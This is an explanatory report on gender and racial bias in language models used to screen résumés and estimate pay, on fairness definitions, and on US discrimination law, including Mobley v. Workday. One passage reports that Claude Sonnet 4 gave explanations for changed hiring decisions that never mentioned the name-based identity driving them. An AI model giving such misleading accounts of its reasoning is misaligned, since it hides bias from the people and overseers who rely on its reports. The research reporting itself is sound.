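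*Before a Human Reads the Name*, a November 2026 study by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, seems to contradict these results. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made male and female versions of each for six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

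Differences in the models tested explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both, but GPT-4o-mini favoured women in decisions about interviews and men in decisions about pay.

The two studies also signalled sex differently. Gao and colleagues used names, and Keita and colleagues added titles, pronouns and gendered descriptions. Their applicants were Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A model that assigns higher pay to technical leads than to people managers may be responding to the job as well as to the applicant's sex.

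To separate the two kinds of cue, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also created crossed versions, such as Mr. Allen with Mrs. Walker's descriptions. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they tested the other four models. In the role of ordinary recruiter, these changes raised the estimated salary by:

| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
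| **GPT-4o-mini** | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| **DeepSeek** | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| **Llama** | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| **Mistral** | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

Most of the contradiction disappears for GPT-4o-mini, because a man's name did not raise its salary estimates and the higher pay for men came from the descriptions. For DeepSeek and Llama, the man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate on their own, yet models from both families favoured women in the interview test. The model versions may have differed between the tests, but the results suggest that the question asked also affects which gender a model favours.

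*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) provides better evidence on hiring and pay because it tests both with the same models and the same 120 résumés. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women less pay. Averaged across industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The models are old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, because the work began as a 2024 master's thesis.

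Training against bias may have focused on obvious decisions such as whom to hire, leaving salary estimates to reflect the lower pay of women in the training text. Nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, an audit that checks only interview decisions could miss that a model estimates lower salaries for women.

### Other countries and other cues

The preference for women's names also appears outside the United States. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and submitted each to five models under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap was significant for four of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Résumés with women's names also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace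 culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan.

The results change when details other than a name reveal the applicant's sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as building computers or baking pastries. The models could identify the applicant's sex from these details with over 90% accuracy on a standard measure. When the models scored applicants one at a time, male-coded résumés ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. When they compared each résumé with a version that left these details out, male-coded résumés did better for Chinese and white applicants but worse for Indian and Malay applicants.

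Some of these details may be relevant to the job, since membership in a robotics club can suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues found a similar ranking of the groups in occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither, so job relevance is unlikely to explain everything. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a much larger experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts. In that experiment, the size and direction of the measured bias depended on which cue signalled the group.

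Gender bias can also vary by occupation. For a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then tested how models scored them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap between women and men was close to zero, but women did worse in some occupations dominated by men and better in some dominated by women. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, the wording of the résumés revealed the intended gender 81% of the time. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate when applicants use a model to write a résumé and employers use one to screen it.

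More information about the job may reduce bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring in India, gave models a clear job description and found no significant differences by group and gender for MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, though it found 29 for Nemotron. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the employer, job title, location and date, and both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS favoured women. But the gap for GPT-OSS was only 0.68 points, which a test could easily miss. The newest model in the Gao panel dates from April 2026, so employers may already be using models that none of these studies covered.

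### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models for reasons and adding a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither change reduced bias consistently, and with one of these prompts a Llama model became up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall, depending on the prompt and the names.

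Other studies had similar results. In Japan, an instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender lowered the gap only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could explain. Keita and colleagues found that telling the model to act as a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the salary gap for some models and widened it for others. In the Singapore tests, asking for an explanation slightly increased the average differences between groups, but the effect varied by model.

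Earlier researchers had found that instructing a model not to discriminate worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the effect depended on the prompt, which might explain why results differ between studies. With a short, simple prompt, such instructions almost eliminated racial and gender gaps in interview rates. When the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as text from Meta's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of women and Black applicants. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

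The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. The model accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years' experience and an engineering degree, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience in modern technology companies.

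Removing the name works better, at least for bias that depends on the name. In the Japanese study it necessarily eliminated the gap, because it made the men's and women's applications identical. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with a placeholder in place of the name, and the Singapore results show that applications often contain other clues to the applicant's sex.

### Correcting the model from inside

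Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the model processes a résumé. A language model represents each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

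v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the gender direction scaled to length 1, *v · u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *m* is the midpoint. Suppose texts about men average 4 on this scale and texts about women average −2. The midpoint is then 1, so résumés at 3.5 and −3 both move to 1, while everything at right angles to the gender direction stays the same. The researchers did this at every layer of the model, for both gender and race.

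The correction reduced the gaps in four openly available models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the models inferred race from a college affiliation, although the researchers had found the direction using other cues. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

In the realistic setting, the correction also raised the share of applicants accepted by one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67.0%. That increase is probably larger than closing the gaps alone would produce, so an employer would also have to check whether the model still selected good candidates. Most employers would need the model's developer to apply the correction, because it requires access to the model's activations.

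### Treating similar people similarly

In the interview test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no average gap between women and men, but it gave different answers in 3,759 (7.8%) of the pairs, each made up of a man and a woman with identical records. GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured men, but its answers differed in only 5.4% of pairs. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names and have nothing to do with sex, but the applicants' records still did not justify them.

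Group averages cannot capture this complaint. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), which introduced individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly. In their definition, the difference between two people's results may be no larger than the difference between the people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of chances the system assigns to person *x*, D measures how far apart two people's chances are, and *d* measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. If the insurer counts a year's experience as a distance of 0.05, two applicants who differ only by that year may have interview chances of 60% and 65%, but not 60% and 80%. Identical applicants have a distance of zero, so their chances must be equal, which is the special case that the name swap tests.

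For everyone else, somebody has to decide how different two applicants are. If the insurer counts a year at home with a baby as a large difference, it can treat mothers much worse than other applicants and still satisfy the definition. Dwork and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted the measure of difference to be open to public debate. The definition also allows a company to reject everyone, and it doesn't require two groups to do equally well if their members differ by the chosen measure.

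### What a name swap misses

A person's sex can affect a résumé long before a model reads it. This diagram shows two of the routes:

```
 Sex ────► name and pronouns ──────────► score
  │                                        ▲
  └──────► career recorded in résumé ──────┘
```

A name-swap test changes the name on a résumé and keeps everything else the same. Suppose an insurer scores résumés with a language model that in effect gives everyone 50 points, adds four for each year of experience, and adds one for a woman's name. Maria has six years' experience and scores 75. The same résumé scores 74 under the name Mario, so the test shows a small advantage for women.

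Now suppose that if Maria had been a man, she would have had eight years' experience, because she would not have been expected to stay home with the children. She would then have scored 82. Being a woman adds one point to her score through her name and subtracts eight through her career, a net loss of seven.

Matt Kusner and colleagues defined fairness by this second comparison in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). If Ŷ(a) is the result a person would get if her sex were *a*, and X is everything else known about her, they require

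P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | X = x, A = a)

Counterfactual fairness requires a screening system to make the same decision about a woman as it would have made had she been a man. This comparison changes everything her sex has affected, not just the name on her résumé. A system can meet the requirement by using only inputs that sex does not influence, or by estimating underlying qualities, such as diligence, from her record and basing the decision on those. Both methods need a causal model of how women's and men's lives differ, which data alone usually can't establish.

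Counterfactual fairness may also require too much of an employer. Maria has two years' less practice, which matters if claims handlers improve with practice, and the insurer did not cause that gap. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) therefore estimates how much of the effect of sex or race on a model's score passes through qualifications and how much through proxies such as the name. It uses 60,884 artificial résumés whose education, experience, names and home states follow American statistics.

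Yu and colleagues found that both qualifications and proxies contributed in 53 of their 120 tests. In six, effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled, so an audit of average scores would have missed them. They also report a direct effect of sex or race in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé stated neither. Because the models were given only the résumé, this effect must have come from details that the researchers' categories missed, such as particular first names.

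Yu and colleagues treat differences due to qualifications as potentially lawful and those due to names and addresses as unlawful. They acknowledge that this division is a normative choice. Differences due to experience are potentially lawful only if the job requires that experience, as with the insurer's adjuster's licence, and a causal estimate cannot determine whether it does.

### The objection that sex is not a switch

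Both the name swap and the diagram rely on the assumption that a researcher can change sex without changing other things. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticized the same assumption about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

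They argue that sex, as a social category, is partly made up of the things that the diagram shows as its effects. In a society that expects mothers to interrupt their careers, that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman rather than a separate effect of being one. There may then be no fact about how Maria's life would have gone if her sex alone had been different. On this view, whether a practice discriminates depends on a moral judgement about how it treats people in that social position, and an experiment can't replace that judgement.

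James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that a researcher needs to change only the sex that the decision-maker perceives, not anyone's actual sex. The correspondence test is therefore still valid as an experiment, because the difference between a model's answers to Maria and Mario can be measured without settling what sex consists of. But the claim that Maria would have scored seven points more as a man still depends on assumptions about the life she would have had.

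Even in a name swap, researchers have to decide which signals belong to sex. Keita and colleagues used "Mr." for men and either "Mrs." or "Ms." for women. "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is married, and GPT-3.5's salary gap differed by about $500 depending on which title she had. Researchers can't hold marital status fixed by changing the man's title, because "Mrs." has no male equivalent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that researchers can't settle by experiment which signals belong to sex, but they can report the results for each signal separately, as Keita and colleagues did.

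### Is favouring women also discrimination?

Bias against men in résumé screening is generally discrimination under US law. Title VII protects individual men as well as women, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. If an employer's model rejects a man whom it would have accepted under a woman's name, that looks like disparate treatment, although a court would still have to decide whether the employer intended it. One issue in the lawsuit against Workday is whether the software's supplier can also be liable.

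Some of the gaps are large enough to matter by the usual measures. Given its overall callback rate of 25%, Claude 3 Haiku must have accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of men and 90% of women, a ratio of 0.98, which would pass easily even though the model rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

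No employer chose or measured the bonus that these models give women, and it changes when somebody pastes in a company description. A defender could still call it a correction for records that often understate women's ability, for example because biased supervisors gave them worse ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar argument for using race to correct biased recommendation letters, but their algorithm would learn the size of the correction from later results.

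European law sometimes allows employers to prefer an equally qualified woman where women are underrepresented, provided they assess each candidate individually. The language models' preference for women does not follow that rule. Among the four jobs in the Japanese study, women's advantage was largest for secretaries, who are already mostly women. An employer that used the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested could discriminate against men when choosing whom to hire and against women when setting pay.

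## Mobley v. Workday and the law of disparate impact

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. His lawsuit has become the main American test of whether a supplier of screening software can be liable for discrimination. The court has decided which claims Mobley and the people who joined him may pursue, but it has not yet ruled on evidence about the software's results, and nobody has proved that the software discriminates.

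### What Mobley alleges

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises Mobley's account, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and every company had rejected him. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected 55 minutes later.

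Mobley infers from the timing of his rejections that software made them, and from their number that his qualifications were not the reason. His résumé lists his college, a proxy for race, and his graduation year, 1995, a proxy for age. Many of the employers also made him take personality tests, and he believes people with depression do worse on them.

These inferences are reasonable but not strong. A program can reject someone within an hour by applying a fixed rule that the employer wrote, such as requiring a licence. Long runs of rejections also happen by chance. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of 100 applications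 had that chance of success, all 100 would fail only about once in 2,700 cases. If the chance was 2% because the jobs were popular, 13% of applicants would be rejected all 100 times.

### When a software supplier counts as an employer

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination apply to employers and define the term to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his claim that Workday was an agent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She accepted an amended version that July.

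Lin reasoned that when an employer delegates a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it becomes the employer's agent, whether a person or a program does the work. She relied partly on a 1982 appeals court decision about a pension administrator whose life-expectancy tables led to higher payments for men than for women. The administrator was liable too, because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

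At the hearing, the judge asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a supplier that deliberately builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable as the employers' agent, nobody would be liable.

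Lin also wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program has no part in deciding whom to hire. The outcome of the case may depend on whether Workday's tools are more like the spreadsheet or more like a recruiter. Mobley quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Workday says its customers decide whom to reject, and Lin found only that Mobley's version was plausible.

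Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of disparate treatment. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law Lin applied, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed his disparate-impact claims to go ahead, and accepted the example of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as part of the support for them.

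### The notice to older applicants

The federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims sue together as a "collective", which includes only those who sign up. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 16, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020. The collective is limited to applicants whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Workday must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

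Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in a vacancy and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether people rated "good" or "fair" would count too.

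Workday also argued that the applicants' qualifications varied too much for a joint case and that employers could switch its AI features off. Lin answered that the main question, whether the system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for everyone. An applicant seeking an order to stop the practice does not need to show that she would have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin responded that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

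This decision required little evidence. Lin asked only whether Mobley had made substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and she let Workday challenge the collective later, after both sides exchanged evidence.

### Which attributes the claims cover

Reports differ on whether the case is about sex because Mobley originally sued over race, age and disability only. In November 2025 he asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. Lin agreed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. After her ruling of June 22, 2026, the claims covered these attributes:

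| Law | Attributes |
|---|---|
| **Title VII** | Race (Black applicants) and sex |
| **Age Discrimination in Employment Act** | Age (40 and over) |
| **Americans with Disabilities Act** | Disability |
| **California's Fair Employment and Housing Act** | Race, sex and age |

In June, Lin let the plaintiffs proceed with rewritten versions of two claims she had dismissed in March. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin had dismissed the California claims of applicants who had shown no link to the state. Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a woman with asthma and a history of cancer, who had not explained how the software could detect either. In June she held that California law can apply to applicants anywhere because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The disability claim now alleges that the software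 can infer illness from proxies such as gaps in employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Such gaps also lowered women's scores in the insurer's model, so the theory could help the women in the case too.

Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her March decision that the age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

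Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if the technology ignores protected traits, it could still disadvantage older applicants by using a proxy for age, such as graduation year. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, which would be a better answer to the claims if it published the results.

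### The dispute over suing as a group

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability. A class action can include everyone who fits its definition, while a collective includes only people who sign up. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments from its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and did not give an opinion on whether the software caused any difference.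 (Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.)

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants do just as badly without the software, the software can't be the cause. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections with or without the software. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Suppose employers without the feature interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while similar employers with it interview 10% and 5%. The impact ratio is then 0.80 without the feature and 0.50 with it, which would be good evidence that the feature harms older applicants.

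Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she rejects the group claims, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts needed to analyse Workday's models.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The burden of proof moves between the two sides in three steps.

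A plaintiff first has to show a significant difference in results. The invented insurance company's model led to interviews for 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The Z value, calculated as in the audit of job advertisements, is 4.6, so chance would almost never produce a gap this large. At this stage the plaintiff normally also has to identify the part of the hiring process that caused the difference, but the statute allows a challenge to the whole process if its parts cannot be separated. That could help someone challenging a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

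The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is illegal unless the business needs it. The insurer would argue that its score predicts who will stay two years and earn a good rating, and that it needs such people to handle claims.

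Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less harm, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Suppose the insurer's model predicts 74% of outcomes correctly, and a version that ignores gaps in CVs predicts 73% correctly. The second version would lead to interviews for 300 men and 270 women, raising the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.90. The plaintiff would then have a strong case, but she can discover this version only if her expert gets the insurer's data and retrains the model.

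The Workday case has not got past the first step. The last two steps would work differently for the age claim. Under the age law, an employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it does not have to adopt a less harmful alternative. Most of the attention has gone to the age collective action, although employers have the easiest defence against age claims.

### Why an accurate model may be lawful

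In the second half of *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst examined how Title VII would apply to the kinds of discrimination described in the first. They concluded that much of that discrimination would probably be lawful.

Disparate treatment covers few of these cases because it usually requires a discriminatory motive, and a company that trains a model on its old records normally wants only to find good employees. Using sex as an input would be disparate treatment, but companies can avoid that by removing it from the data. An employer who uses a model to disguise deliberate discrimination breaks the law, but the plaintiff has to prove the motive, and the employer can offer the model as an innocent explanation.

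Disparate impact requires no motive, so it ought to fit algorithmic bias better than disparate treatment does, but employers can defend a practice as a business necessity. They commonly validate a test by showing that people with higher scores later do better at work. A test that a manager made up may well fail this check, but a model is much less likely to, because a learning algorithm has searched the data for whatever predicts the target variable. Barocas and Selbst therefore expected that the defense would usually succeed if the model predicted well and its target variable was related to the job. Few judges would object to employee retention as a target.

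In the earlier example, supervisors treated women so badly that many left within two years. The insurer's model therefore correctly predicts that women will leave sooner. Because staying is relevant to the job, the company could use its own mistreatment of women to justify not hiring more of them.

The search for a less discriminatory alternative has the same problem. A fairer model matches biased records less closely, so it would appear to serve the employer's needs less well. The plaintiff would need better data to show otherwise, and the employer could reply that collecting it costs too much.

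### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the conflict over repair

An employer who tries to fix such a problem also risks being sued by the people the fix disadvantages. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters seeking promotion. Among the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters, all but one of them white, then sued over the promotions they had lost.

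In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which is allowed only if the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The unequal pass rates, with an impact ratio of only 0.54 for Black candidates, were not enough because the city might have been able to defend the exam as job related.

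Barocas and Selbst saw the same danger for employers that correct a model after seeing its results. If the insurer scores this year's applicants, notices that few women have passed and rescores everybody with a new model, the men who lose their interviews have a complaint like the firefighters'. The insurer is in a better position if it tests the model before using it, because the majority in *Ricci* said employers may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while designing a test.

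This conflict reflects an old disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. Supporters of anticlassification think the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, whichever group benefits. They see nothing wrong with the insurer's model, which does not use sex, but object to adding points for women. Supporters of antisubordination think the law should stop practices that keep a group in an inferior position, even if that means taking group membership into account. They object to the model because it passes on an existing disadvantage, and may accept the extra points.

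Better data can sometimes satisfy both sides. If supervisors have underrated women, correcting the ratings makes the model more accurate and fairer. But if the records are accurate and women do leave sooner because of how the company treats them, only deliberately adjusting the results will help. Barocas and Selbst thought that American courts, which had moved towards anticlassification, were unlikely to permit this.

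### Pauline Kim's reply

Pauline Kim, an employment law scholar, agreed that the usual three steps suit models badly but thought that Title VII itself could still cover them. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), she relied on a clause that forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of their sex or another protected attribute. Scoring models classify people, and Kim called the harm this can cause "classification bias." She argued that the clause covers it whether or not anyone intended it.

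Kim would also require the employer to show that its data are accurate and representative and that the model has no built-in bias. Showing only that a model's scores correlate with later performance means little when an algorithm built the model by looking for such correlations. The insurer would then have to defend its supervisors' ratings, which it could take for granted under the ordinary test. This puts the burden on the employer, which has the data. In return, Kim would let an employer defend a model by showing that its overall results are even across groups.

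Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* protects people who have already taken a test and relied on its results. In Kim's view, the decision does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants, who have no claim to the old version.

Kim's reading fits the words of the statute, but a judge who thinks "because of" implies a motive could reject it. Lin's orders in the Workday case use the traditional elements, so they don't test Kim's reading. Lin's decision to treat the whole recommendation system as one practice still gives plaintiffs some of what Kim wanted, because they can challenge a model without working out which input caused the harm.

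Kim and Barocas later worked together on *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which is more hopeful about the third step. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, so a less harmful alternative often exists. The paper argues that companies should have a duty to look for one, so that plaintiffs would not have to.

### The federal retreat

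In 2024, the EEOC urged Lin not to dismiss Mobley's case. It cited its own guidance on checking hiring software for adverse impact but later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. That September, the EEOC decided to close the pending complaints that relied on disparate impact.

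The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's rules on disparate impact were constitutional. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. The office argues that unequal effects should lead to liability only when they "give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026)). It also says the plaintiff must prove that a practice is unreasonable, according to the National Law Review, and rejects the EEOC's guidelines on validation studies. Three weeks later the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)).

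Under the department's standard, a model that picked up a bias from old records would seldom break the law, because the bias would not show that anybody intended to discriminate. But the opinion is not a court ruling. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that the opinion does not change Title VII and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The opinion also focuses on race, where the Constitution limits the government most strictly. Its argument is weaker for sex and weaker still for age, so it should have little effect on the older applicants' claim against Workday.

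*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring procedures for unintentional bias. Employers that stop testing may lose a private lawsuit over a gap they could have found, but those that test and then change their procedure may have to explain why they took race or sex into account.

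Credit regulators have also moved away from disparate impact. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to its credit rules, proposed that November, rests on the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The Apple Card investigation left open whether the bank's inputs put women at an unjustified disadvantage, but under the Bureau's reading of the Act, the answer does not matter in federal law.

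### What private plaintiffs can still do

An applicant who wants to sue under Title VII must first complain to the EEOC. If the agency closes her complaint without investigating, she can still go to court, but she loses the help of its power to demand the employer's records before a lawsuit. That loss matters more with software than with a written test, because most applicants don't know how a program scored them.

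Some plaintiffs sue under other laws instead of claiming disparate impact. The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* rely on credit-reporting law. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over layoffs, alleging that the company had used AI tools that penalised people who had taken parental or medical leave. Meta denies this. Federal law forbids employers from counting protected family or medical leave against an employee, so such plaintiffs may not need statistics comparing women with men.

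The alleged mechanism would be easy to create by accident. If a program adds up each person's work over 12 months, someone who was on leave for four of them gets two-thirds of the score of an equally productive colleague. If women took longer leave, more women than men would fall below the threshold. The employees have to prove that Meta's tools did something like this.

### New York City's audit law

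Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

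The law does not require employers to fix anything an audit finds. The audits need not cover age or disability, so they would not test most of what Mobley originally alleged. They can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half the women and half the men do, but men hold 70 of the top 100 places and the employer interviews only those 100 people. The impact ratio would be 1.00, even though 70 men and 30 women got interviews.

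Few employers seem to comply. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace a human decision or weigh heavily in it, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to their December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement.

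### State rules

California has the most detailed state rules on automated hiring. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that the ban on employment discrimination covers automated decision systems, including those run by an employer's agent. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias. These requirements give plaintiffs some of the evidence they need for the first and third steps. From January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to tell applicants about such systems. California's rules may also matter to applicants in other states, because Lin has held that the state's employment law can apply to Workday's conduct towards them.

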